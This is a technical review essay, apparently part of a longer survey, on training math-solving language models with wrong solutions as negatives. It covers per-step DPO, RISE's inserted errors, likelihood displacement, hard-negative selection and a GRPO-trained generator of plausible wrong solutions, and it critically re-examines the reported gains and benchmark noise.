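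The eightfold figure compares amounts of data, not accuracy or error rates. Because SFT improves so slowly with more data, a modest drop in error can be equivalent to a large multiple of the data. If the error follows the fitted curves exactly, eight times the data multiplies it by 8^−0.15 = 0.73 on GSM8K and 8^−0.05 = 0.90 on MATH. A solver that got 60% of MATH problems wrong would then get 54% wrong. On GSM8K, where the curve is steeper, the same one-tenth reduction in error would take only twice the data.

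Self-generated correct solutions had already doubled the value of the data, so the wrong solutions contributed roughly a factor of four to the eightfold gain.

The multiple also leaves out the extra computation. If a failed solution has eight steps, then eight failures with five completions per step require 320 completions per problem, or about 41 million for 128,000 problems. Setlur and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs, while the synthetic problems and solutions cost about $3,000 in OpenAI credits. Per-step DPO therefore needs fewer new problems but more sampling, which is worthwhile only when problems are scarce or expensive.

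Another reason for caution about the exact figure is that Setlur and colleagues did not run repeated trials where computing power was short, as they acknowledge in the checklist published with the conference version. They argue that the consistent trend across training set sizes partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but less so for a multiple estimated from the distance between two shallow curves.

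They also assumed that the answers from GPT-4 and Gemini were correct after light filtering. If a reference answer is wrong, correct completions fail the check as false negatives, and the algorithm may identify a good step as the fatal one. They note that this problem would get worse with harder mathematics.

All of this evidence is in-domain. The training problems deliberately imitated GSM8K and MATH problems, and the test problems were held-out ones from the same two collections. Setlur and colleagues did not test other subjects, reworded questions or misleading additions, and they call transfer important future work. They argue theoretically that per-step training improves robustness by giving more weight to rare but decisive steps. Even if that is right, it concerns decisive steps like those in the training problems.

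### When whole solutions are paired

The comparison with ordinary DPO is the most direct evidence that the location of the error matters. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues ran DPO on correct solutions paired with arbitrary incorrect ones to the same problems. This did not improve on SFT, and performance fell as they added problems. Adjusting β didn't fully prevent the decline. Choosing pairs whose texts differed as much as possible helped somewhat, but still fell short of per-step DPO.

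Their explanation is that training on an arbitrary pair assigns credit badly. It raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including spurious ones, and lowers that of every step in the failed one, including sound ones. Measurements of step values fit this account. Per-step DPO raised the average success rate at every stage of a solution, whereas ordinary DPO did not improve it at the early steps, where a mistake is hardest to recover from. Hwang and colleagues saw the same weakness on MATH, where training on whole-solution pairs raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score only from 34.8% to 34.9%.

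Whole-solution pairs can work with a different loss. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a method called IRPO, which adds a loss term that directly rewards raising the correct solution's probability. Plain DPO can let that probability fall, and the added term guards against this. IRPO contrasts whole traces and still improves results on GSM8K, MATH and ARC, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). The failure that Setlur and colleagues found is therefore specific to arbitrary pairs under the plain DPO loss.

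### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons mostly involve Step-DPO, a closely related method from 2024. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes Step-DPO as comparing possible next steps after a correct opening and targeting the first error. Step-DPO resembles per-step DPO, but a judge can locate the error by reading the solution instead of relying on repeated completions.

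The gains from Step-DPO have been small. In *MDPO* (2025), Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2% on MATH before further training, 54.6% after ordinary DPO and 55.1% after Step-DPO. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO changed MATH scores by −0.8 to +1.2 points and GSM8K scores by +0.1 to +1.9 points, depending on the starting model. A version that scored every step, instead of only the first wrong one, did better.

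*Step-KTO* (2025) reported the opposite result, with whole-solution pairs leading to a slightly higher score than step-level pairs. After one round of training an 8-billion-parameter model, Step-DPO reached 56.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, using a 70-billion-parameter model to locate the errors. IRPO, which used whole solutions, reached 58.2%. The difference is seven problems, too few to establish that whole solutions are better, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that locating the first error is essential.

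All three comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, and none repeats the original experiment with growing training sets, so they do not test the eightfold figure. But their results are a reason not to count on a large gain in accuracy from training a newer model on first-error pairs, since the model may already know much of what it would learn from them.

Later work has kept the general approach more than the specific recipe. *VinePPO* (2024) runs completions from intermediate steps during reinforcement learning, so the step values stay current as the solver changes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains a model on step-level pairs before teaching it to correct itself. Researchers have also narrowed penalties to single tokens and searched for the point at which a reworded question makes a solver go wrong.

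The computation required has become a bigger obstacle as solutions have grown longer. At five completions per step, a solution of 100 steps needs 500 completions, each of which may run to thousands of words. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses a smaller model for this work and reports producing preference pairs of comparable quality much faster. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 work, calls repeated completions from each step "prohibitively expensive" for long reasoning. In its method, the solver instead compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement. The method fine-tunes the solver on the steps before the error plus the replacement, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning.

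This gave an average score of 34.9% across four difficult competition tests, compared with 32.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The published averages, 33.72 and 28.26, show a wider gap because they also include the training problems. Some of the gain may come from the reference solutions, which plain reinforcement learning didn't use.

Yang and colleagues also found a case in which locating the error isn't enough. For 334 problems that their solver had failed in all 128 attempts, they let it continue from different points in its failed solutions. It succeeded 0.071% of the time when it continued after the first wrong step, 0.073% when it restarted just before that step, and 1.56% when it continued with the replacement step in place. On problems this hard, the success rate is close to zero both before and after the error, so a search based on step values has no drop to detect.

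## Writing small errors into correct solutions

Finding the step that made a solution fail takes many extra completions. Starting from a correct solution and breaking one of its steps takes less computation, because the location of the error is known in advance. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a training method called RISE. The solver writes small errors into its own correct steps, and DPO then trains it to prefer the original steps to the damaged ones.

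Step-level methods mostly target steps that don't follow from the ones before. Xu and colleagues argue that solvers more often choose a sensible next step and then carry it out wrongly. They gave GPT-4o solutions to MATH problems written by Qwen2-7B models, along with the reference answers, and had it classify the first error in each failed solution. About 75% of the errors were slips within a step, and miscalculations alone made up about 60%. The other slips were wrong substitutions, omitted terms, terms in the wrong order and wrong operation signs. Xu and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 46.

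The 75% is the highest figure they found, and across five other combinations of model and test, the same five types made up between 59% and 71% of errors. The labels also describe what is wrong with a step, not why the solver wrote it. If a solver takes 25% of $40 when it should take 25% of $30, the error would be labeled a substitution, but the cause may be a belief that the two percentage changes cancel.

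### Breaking one step

RISE samples five solutions to each of about 9,000 problems and picks one correct and one incorrect solution, which form an ordinary DPO pair. The solver then goes through the correct solution step by step. At each step, it gets an instruction to introduce one type of error without mentioning it, by replacing a number or symbol, swapping two terms or deleting a term. Here is how the edits could change the first step of the price problem, "The cut leaves 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 40 − 10 = $30":

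| Edit | Type of error | Damaged step |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a result | Miscalculation | 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 40 − 12 = $28 |
| Replace an input | Wrong substitution | 40 − 0.25 × 30 = 40 − 7.50 = $32.50 |
| Delete a term | Omission | 0.25 × 40 = $10 |
| Swap two terms | Wrong order | 0.25 × 40 − 40 = 10 − 40 = −$30 |
| Replace a sign | Wrong operation | 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 40 + 10 = $50 |

Some of these are much more convincing than others. Nobody would accept a price of −$30, but people sometimes report the discount as the price. An edit can even reproduce a misconception. For example, the next step of the solution is 30 + 0.25 × 30 = $37.50, and changing the second 30 to 40 gives 30 + 0.25 × 40 = $40.

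RISE then discards edits that changed too much, measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A typical edit changes about ten tokens. The filter doesn't check that the edited step is wrong, because Xu and colleagues expect almost any change to a number or sign to break a calculation. That is usually true, but swapping the terms in 30 + 7.50 leaves the step correct, and the pair then trains the solver against a correct step labeled as wrong.

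From the edits that remain, RISE picks one per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama-3.1 models, whose solutions are longer. Each edited pair contrasts the original step with its damaged version after the same earlier steps. The full loss is

L = L_edit + L_full + λ · 1[r < 0] · L_NLL

L_edit is the DPO loss on edited steps, and L_full is the DPO loss on whole solutions. L_NLL is −log π(y⁺|x), the negative log-likelihood of the correct text, so reducing it makes that text more probable. r is the correct text's log-ratio from the DPO loss. The bracket equals 1 when r is negative and 0 otherwise, so the last term applies only when the correct text has become less probable. Xu and colleagues set that term's weight, λ, to 0.05.

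### Why the correct solution can lose probability

They added the last term because the DPO loss can fall while both texts become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single question and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

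A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for every word in its vocabulary. The better a word's list matches the hidden state, the higher the word's score. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected words' lists, towards the preferred word's list and away from the rejected word's.

Suppose each list has one number: 3 for "No", 4 for "Never" and −3 for "Yes". Subtracting the number for "Never" from the number for "No" gives −1. Moving the hidden state by −1 changes the score of "No" by −3, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains one point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains six points on "No".

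In a longer text, the words before the edit have identical contexts in both versions, so they cancel out of the DPO loss. The words after it are often the same, but their contexts differ slightly. Training pushes a word's score up in the correct version and down in the damaged one, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. If a word has a probability of 0.99 after the correct calculation and 0.80 after the damaged one, the downward push is 20 times as large as the upward push. The two hidden states are nearly the same, so much of the downward push carries over to the correct version.

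Razin and colleagues also tested which pairs cause the most displacement, using groups of 512 pairs of chat responses. Pairs whose hidden states were similar, by a score that sums over the whole response, lost the most probability. Edit distance was a poor predictor. RISE's pairs could still cause displacement, since chat data may contain few pairs as close as RISE's. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several sets of chat pairs with average edit distances of 370 to 542 tokens, while a RISE edit changes about ten tokens.

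One remedy is to discard pairs whose two responses are too similar. In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar hidden states, and this worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss. But this remedy hardly suits a method built on near misses, because its pairs are informative due to their similarity.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IRPO, gives the best evidence for the likelihood term in mathematics. Llama-2-70B-Chat was trained on pairs of its own correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, and its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% with plain DPO and to 73.1% with the added term. Plain DPO made correct solutions less probable, while adding the term made them more probable. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it also made the incorrect ones more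 probable. The preference pairs were ordinary whole solutions, so displacement doesn't require nearly identical texts.

Mathematics may be especially vulnerable because few possible responses to a problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. Probability that leaves a correct solution will therefore often go to a wrong one. GRPO has a similar problem. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes incorrect traces that lower the probability of tokens almost identical to those in correct traces.

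The likelihood term can also do harm. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding it to DPO on chat data roughly halved both of the model's scores. In RISE, removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so displacement was apparently not a serious problem with those settings.

### How much the edited pairs add

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. The gains were smaller for larger models. On MATH, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rose from 68.8% to 69.8% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 65.0% to 66.4%. Step-DPO, which uses GPT-4 to help annotate errors, scored lower than RISE on MATH with the 7B Qwen2 model (55.8%) but higher with the 72B model (70.8%).

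Results on harder competition problems were mixed. The two large models solved four and seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the same as before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that slips were not why the models failed on problems this hard. On Odyssey-MATH, which they count as out-of-domain, Qwen2-72B-Instruct improved from 45.7% to 49.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

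These totals include the effect of the ordinary whole-solution pairs. Xu and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models on ordinary pairs alone, which isolates the contribution of the edited pairs. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary and edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 52.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
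| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.0 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 48.3 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B | GSM8K | 86.35 | 86.95 | 88.62 |
| Ministral-8B | MATH | 53.62 | 54.18 | 54.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 91.81 | 92.49 | 92.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 74.36 | 75.00 | 75.06 |

For Qwen2-7B on MATH, ordinary pairs account for 6.0 points of the 7.7-point gain and edited pairs for the other 1.7. For the newer Qwen2.5-7B, edited pairs added 0.06 points, or three problems out of 5,000. Even these small gains may not all come from the edits, because the models trained on edited pairs had more pairs in total. A fairer test would have given the other models additional ordinary pairs.

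When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on edited pairs alone, it reached 88.0% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH, within 0.3 points of its scores with ordinary pairs. Edited pairs could be useful for problems that a solver rarely gets wrong, since the errors need not come from actual failures.

Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the same correct solutions, without any wrong ones, gave 87.8% on GSM8K and 59.1% on MATH. RISE scored less than a point higher on each test, so most of the improvement in mathematics seems to come from the correct solutions.

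Outside mathematics, however, fine-tuning cut accuracy on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5% and ordinary DPO to 45.1%. DPO's result suggests that much of the protection probably comes from training on preferences and staying close to a reference model, rather than from the edited errors.

The list of five error types doesn't seem to matter much. Xu and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with "Edit the current step to introduce an error", and Qwen2-7B still scored 88.3% on GSM8K and 59.7% on MATH. When they kept the list but made one type of error dominant, MATH accuracy fell to between 58.6% and 59.0%. Variety may therefore help more than matching a list of common errors. Adding more edited pairs per problem lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on both tests.

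### Fewer slips and more misunderstandings

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o again to see which errors had gone away. After RISE training, Qwen2-7B made fewer substitution errors and left out fewer terms on MATH, while ordinary DPO did not reduce either kind of error. One would expect this if the solver had learned from the edits.

Other errors, mostly misunderstandings of a problem or a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though they increased slightly less with RISE. The training may have made the solver's understanding worse. It could also have removed early slips that hid existing misunderstandings, because GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution.

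Some of the gains transferred to other subjects. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, Qwen2-7B filled in 23.2% of the cells correctly after RISE, compared with 21.5% before training and 20.8% after ordinary DPO. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 13.5% to 12.0% after RISE and to 8.8% after ordinary DPO, though its share of fully solved puzzles rose slightly with both methods.

On HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 60.3% to 67.6% with RISE and to 65.2% with ordinary DPO. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between the two methods is about four problems. On MBPP, another programming test, RISE beat ordinary DPO by less than a percentage point for both models. Xu and colleagues did not test reworded questions or misleading additions, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to such changes.

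### Who should write the errors

RISE uses the solver as its own editor because Xu and colleagues expect it to identify the tokens that are easy to get wrong, but they did not compare it with another editor. The errors a model makes on request may also differ from those it makes by accident, which would make them poor training targets.

Singh, Su and Howard (2026) made the opposite choice in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, where the questions require combining information from two tables. GPT-4o wrote the correct traces, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each one with plausible errors in its numbers, logic or names. In one example, the task is to find the total price of products that have a certain attribute and are in level 8 of a catalogue. Two products have the attribute, but one is in level 9. The wrong trace skips the level check and adds both prices, giving 1303.81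 instead of 687.59. Each step it takes is reasonable, so an editor that only changed numbers and signs within steps would be unlikely to produce it.

Three open models were trained on 1,920 pairs of correct and wrong traces with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which removes the reference model from the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss and adds a likelihood term for the correct trace. Averaged over four tests, Qwen3-14B scored 30.5% after fine-tuning on correct traces, 41.3% after CPO, and 16.8% after plain DPO on the same pairs. The other two models also did best with CPO, scoring 34.3% and 33.0%, up from 23.8% and 28.8% after fine-tuning on correct traces. CPO started from those fine-tuned models and continued to train on the correct traces, so the wrong traces may not account for all of the improvement.

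The gains also carried over to questions with three tables. On the three-table part of MMQA, the collection that supplied the training questions, Qwen3-14B scored 27.0% after fine-tuning on correct traces and 40.9% after CPO. CPO was also best on a second three-table test, but every score there is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests the test had only 16 questions.

Singh and colleagues found that using different models for the correct and incorrect traces consistently worked better than using one model for both. They suggest that traces from a single model are too similar in style for the solver to tell right from wrong. But if the style differs, a solver can learn the style instead of the reasoning, the same concern raised by HellaSwag's machine-written endings. The wrong traces were a little longer than the correct ones and used a larger vocabulary.

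Huang and Goyal's experiments on chat responses show that a model can pick up differences in style when the preferred and rejected responses come from different models. In their Gemma and Mistral pairs, for example, Gemma's responses contained more emojis. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of its own responses raised its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 12.6% to 22.4%, but the win rate was only 13.3% when the preferred response always came from Gemma and the rejected one always came from Mistral. Those pairs lowered a smaller Llama model's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%.

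Their measure of a good pair divides the difference in quality by the total difference between the texts. By that standard, RISE's small edits look nearly ideal, since almost every change is relevant to the error. The multi-table result is evidence against this, and style alone can't explain it, because imitating GPT-4o's style doesn't help a model find the right figure in a table. The model could still have learned useful habits from GPT-4o that are unrelated to the errors. Pairing GPT-4o's correct traces with correct traces from Gemini would help separate these effects.

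Asking another model for an error also doesn't guarantee a useful one. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number only once. One student project had GPT-3.5-Turbo write flawed solutions for training. In one sample, the numbers are 23, 20 and 19 and the target is 82, but the model's answer, (23 + 23) / 2 × 20 + 19, uses 23 twice and equals 479.

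The students included this sample to illustrate the error of using a number twice. But (23 + 23) / 2 is just 23, so using 23 once gives the same wrong total. No combination of these three numbers makes 82, so there is also no correct solution to compare it with. A much better near miss would be (23 − 19) × 20 = 80. Di and colleagues rely less on the prompt by using reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes convincing wrong solutions.

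### Selecting errors that a model really made

Researchers can also choose from errors that already exist. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, started with about 600,000 solutions written by a model with seven billion parameters. A program scored each solution on six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer, partly by comparing it with a reference solution. The weighted sum of these scores is the solution's overall "wrongness". Lu and colleagues discarded solutions that were nearly perfect or hopeless, keeping about 10,000 pairs in which the wrong solution had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in structure or logic.

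In their example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The wrong solution correctly finds the discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives his change as $8.00 instead of $9.20. The program detects the contradiction between the last two steps. With the published weights, the solution's wrongness is 0.37, of which 0.25 comes from the wrong final answer. The solution is a near miss much like a RISE edit, although no one requested the error.

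Lu and colleagues compared their selected pairs with random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the selected pairs raised MATH accuracy 1.5 to 1.9 points above the starting model, while random pairs lowered it by about a point in every case. On GSM8K, the selected pairs beat the random ones by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The results are averaged over three to five runs, and the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

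This is a larger advantage over ordinary pairs than RISE had in most of its comparisons, but it isn't clear that better negatives produced it. Lu and colleagues also weighted their pairs unequally, while the random pairs all had equal weight. The selection favours errors the model is confident about and the weighting favours those it is less confident about, so the two changes partly work against each other. The program also favoured correct solutions with well-structured reasoning, so the positives may have been better too.

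The wrong solutions also came from a larger model than the ones being trained. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these solutions may contain reasoning the smaller models would never produce, and propose collecting errors from the smaller models instead.

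## Training a generator to produce convincing wrong solutions

Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write wrong solutions, instead of editing correct ones or selecting from existing failures. They rewarded the model when its answer was wrong but its reasoning looked right, and they call the resulting solutions Plausible Negative Samples (PNS). The solver then trains with DPO on pairs of solutions to the same problem, learning to prefer one of its own correct solutions to a PNS solution.

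The generator's solutions must be both wrong and convincing, and these aims conflict. A model that reasons well tends to reach the right answer, while one that makes mistakes on purpose tends to make obvious ones. Reinforcement learning lets the generator use trial and error to find solutions that meet both aims.

### A reward for being wrong

The generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trains with GRPO for 200 steps on English-language problems from DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. It writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward r:

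- r = −1 if the format is wrong
- r = 0.5 · C if the format is right and the answer is correct
- r = 1 + 0.5 · R + 0.5 · C if the format is right and the answer is incorrect

R is a score from a reward model and C is a score from a language model acting as a judge. Both run from 0 to 1.

To pass the format check, a response must separate its reasoning from its final text, leave neither part empty, and end with a boxed final answer. A judge must also find mathematical work that a reader could check, such as equations or intermediate results, and not just a plan. A response that fails any of these tests gets −1, however good the rest is.

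The reward model behind R is a four-billion-parameter model that Di and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For a pair with scores s⁺ and s⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + λ(s⁺ + s⁻)²

The first term pushes the correct solution's score above the incorrect one's. The second keeps the two scores balanced around zero. It is zero for scores of 3 and −3 but adds 64λ to the loss for scores of 7 and 1, which have the same gap. The reward calculation clips each score to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounds it to the nearest of eleven fixed values (−3.5, −3, −2.5, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5), and rescales it as R = (rounded score + 3.5) / 7.

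For C, the judge gives 0 to 3 points on each of four questions: whether the reasoning is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, whether the response follows instructions, and whether it avoids repetition and mixed languages. C is the total divided by 12.

Here is how four responses to the price problem might fare, with invented scores from the reward model and the judge:

| Response | Reward-model score | R | C | Reward |
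|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of $40 is $10, so the price falls to $30. Adding 25% puts $10 back." Box: $40 | 2.8, rounded to 3 | 0.93 | 11/12 | 1.92 |
| Correct working that reaches $37.50. Box: $40 | −1.4, rounded to −1 | 0.36 | 9/12 | 1.55 |
| Correct working. Box: $37.50 | Not used | – | 12/12 | 0.50 |
| The misconception again, with an empty box | Not used | – | – | −1 |

A well-formatted wrong answer receives a reward of at least 1, and a correct answer receives at most 0.5. Di and colleagues give correct answers this small reward to keep the writing from deteriorating. But if these four responses formed a GRPO group, the mean reward would be 0.74 and the correct solution would have an advantage of −0.22, so training would make it less likely.

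Once the generator nearly always produces well-formatted wrong answers, only R and C distinguish one response from another, and training favours the most convincing errors.

### Closing off the shortcuts

A generator trained to produce wrong answers will find easy ways to do so. The simplest is to leave the answer box empty, so that the checker has no correct answer to find. The format check removes the benefit of doing this. R and C are meant to discourage nonsense and sudden changes of answer, and rounding limits how much the generator can gain by exploiting the reward model. For example, raw scores of 2.3 and 2.7 both round to 2.5, so a change in wording that raises the score from 2.3 to 2.7 doesn't increase the reward.

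The second response in the table is a shortcut that the formula penalizes only mildly. The judge's score of zero for consistency lowers the reward by just 0.125. Any further penalty depends on whether the reward model detects that the boxed answer contradicts the working.

Di and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by training generators with one part missing. They used each generator's solutions as the rejected texts in DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time without reinforcement learning beforehand. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests and two science tests.

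| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| PNS, full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without the wrong-answer condition | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| Without the format check | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Without the reward model | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| With unrounded reward-model scores | 32.34 | 59.44 |

Removing the wrong-answer condition did by far the most damage, lowering the solver's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from 75.0% to 66.4%. Without the condition, the generator can write correct solutions, and DPO then trains the solver against them. Di and colleagues attribute the drop to a missing contrast between the two texts in each pair. The drop looks more like the effect of a training set full of false negatives, because a missing contrast should leave the solver about where it started, and it ended up well below that.

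Some false negatives could get through even with the full reward. If the answer key were wrong, a flawless solution would score highly with both the reward model and the judge, earning close to the maximum of 2. The same would happen if the checker failed to recognize a right answer in an unusual form, such as 75/2 for $37.50. A generator trained this way will tend to exploit mistakes in the answer key, because correct reasoning is the most plausible kind.

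Removing the reward model, or just the rounding, left the solver slightly worse at mathematics than it was without any training. Di and colleagues report that removing the judged score C does similar harm, but they give no figures for it. They say rounding helps because it protects against a generator that learns to exploit small differences in the score late in training.

### How convincing the negatives were

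In one example, the reward model scored a PNS solution at +3.34, a correct solution to the same problem at +3.21, and an ordinary failure at −3.13. To compare whole sets of solutions, Di and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the scores in one set would have to move to match the distribution of scores in the other. PNS solutions were 1.12 points from correct ones, while ordinary failures were 3.70 points away, more than half the width of the clipped scale.

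The scores in this comparison came from the same reward model that the generator was trained to score well on, so a small distance mainly confirms that the training worked. The evidence that the solutions are convincing would be stronger if people, or a model that played no part in the training, also found them hard to reject.

The reward model also makes mistakes. It ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly, but only 81.37% of pairs built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to MATH500. On those pairs, it still did much better than GPT-4.1, at 72.67%, and the model it was built from, at 48.45%. Some PNS solutions may therefore contain errors that a careful reader would spot but the reward model misses. The reward model stays fixed while the generator trains, so it can't learn to catch these errors, unlike a critic that competes with its generator.

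Di and colleagues also had another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, assign each wrong solution to one category in a long list. Ordinary failures mostly contained faulty inferences or false premises, while PNS solutions mostly contained false facts, misstated theorems or wrong definitions. For instance, a solution might say that the interior angles of a hexagon add up to (6 − 1) × 180° = 900°, so each angle of a regular hexagon is 150°. The correct formula uses 6 − 2 and gives 120° for each angle. Because the rest of the solution follows from the wrong formula, it looks consistent, and a reader has to know the theorem to notice the error.

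Di and colleagues say this makes PNS solutions good training material, because telling them from correct solutions takes mathematical understanding, not just the ability to spot incoherence. But the same result suggests that PNS solutions are poorly targeted. If a solver's own failures are mostly faulty inferences, training it against false theorems addresses errors it seldom makes. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice results also support using negatives that had fooled the model being trained.

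### Half a point, not two

Di and colleagues tested the method on three solvers already trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They report in their abstract an average improvement of 2.03% over such models, and in their introduction they attribute the figure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the results of the February 2026 version, however, that model's average rises by 0.46, from 39.43 to 39.89. The 2.03 is the difference between 39.89 and 37.86, the average of a model that was fine-tuned on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning. The difference is so large because that fine-tuning had made the model worse.

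The averages themselves are too low. There are seven tests, but every published average equals the sum of the seven scores divided by eight. The error doesn't change the ranking of the methods, since it shrinks every average by the same proportion. Dividing by seven gives these means:

| Solver | Before any training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, then PNS | Gain from PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
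| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.32 | 45.06 | 45.59 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.15 | 36.73 | 37.36 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.52 | 28.03 | 28.31 | 0.28 |

Reinforcement learning added 3.6 to 5.5 points, and applying PNS afterwards added about half a point more. Without reinforcement learning, PNS raised the mean for Qwen2.5-7B by about two points, from 40.32 to 42.33. This gain was less than half of the gain from reinforcement learning, and most of the benefit of PNS disappeared when reinforcement learning came first.

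The average gains are small, but some individual results rose or fell by more. This table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding PNS to a solver already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +2.00 |
| AIME 2024 | +3.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.34 | +1.33 | +1.67 |
| Olympiad | −1.78 | −0.59 | +0.30 |
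| AMC | −1.20 | −0.12 | −2.41 |
| ARC | +4.77 | +0.42 | −0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −3.54 | +2.53 | +0.50 |

ARC and GPQA-Diamond are the two out-of-domain tests. All three solvers improved on MATH500 and both years of AIME but got worse on AMC, another set of competition problems. There is no obvious reason why learning to reject subtle errors should help on AIME but hurt on AMC.

Di and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-7B's ARC score, which rose from 85.67% to 90.44%, as a sign that the skill transfers beyond mathematics. The gain of 56 questions out of 1,172 is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. But the same model scored lower on GPQA-Diamond, the harder science test, and the other two solvers' ARC scores barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B's overall gain also depends on ARC, since its mean on the other six tests was 38.30 with reinforcement learning alone and 38.11 after PNS.

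None of the seven tests used reworded problems or problems with misleading text added, so they don't show whether PNS makes a solver more robust to such changes.

### What a few dozen problems can show

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 3.67-point rise for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to about one problem. Di and colleagues averaged the solver's results over ten attempts at each problem, which means it went from 33 correct attempts out of 300 to 44. Ten of the 11 extra successes could have come from a single problem that the solver had previously failed on every attempt.

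Averaging over repeated attempts is good practice. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that AIME 2024 scores could vary by up to 15 points depending only on the random seed used to generate the answers. They recommend at least ten runs, which Di and colleagues provided. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several recently published models under uniform conditions, the reported improvements over the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model fell within the range of that model's own scores across runs. Some uncertainty remains even with several attempts per problem. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 evaluations of one unchanged model, each with eight attempts per problem, and the AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points.

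But as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, repeated attempts reduce only the noise that arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. They don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, since 30 other problems of the same difficulty would have favoured the two models differently.

After comparing many pairs of models, Wang offers a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models that answer each question once:

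SE ≈ √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is a model's accuracy and N is the number of questions. With p = 0.11 and N = 30, this gives 5.7 points. To estimate how much ten attempts help, suppose that the standard error due to the questions is half the standard error due to the answers, which is near the upper end of what Wang found on MATH500. The questions then account for a fifth of the variance, and ten attempts divide the other four fifths by ten. The standard error falls to

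√( 0.11 × 0.89 / 30 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) ) = 0.030

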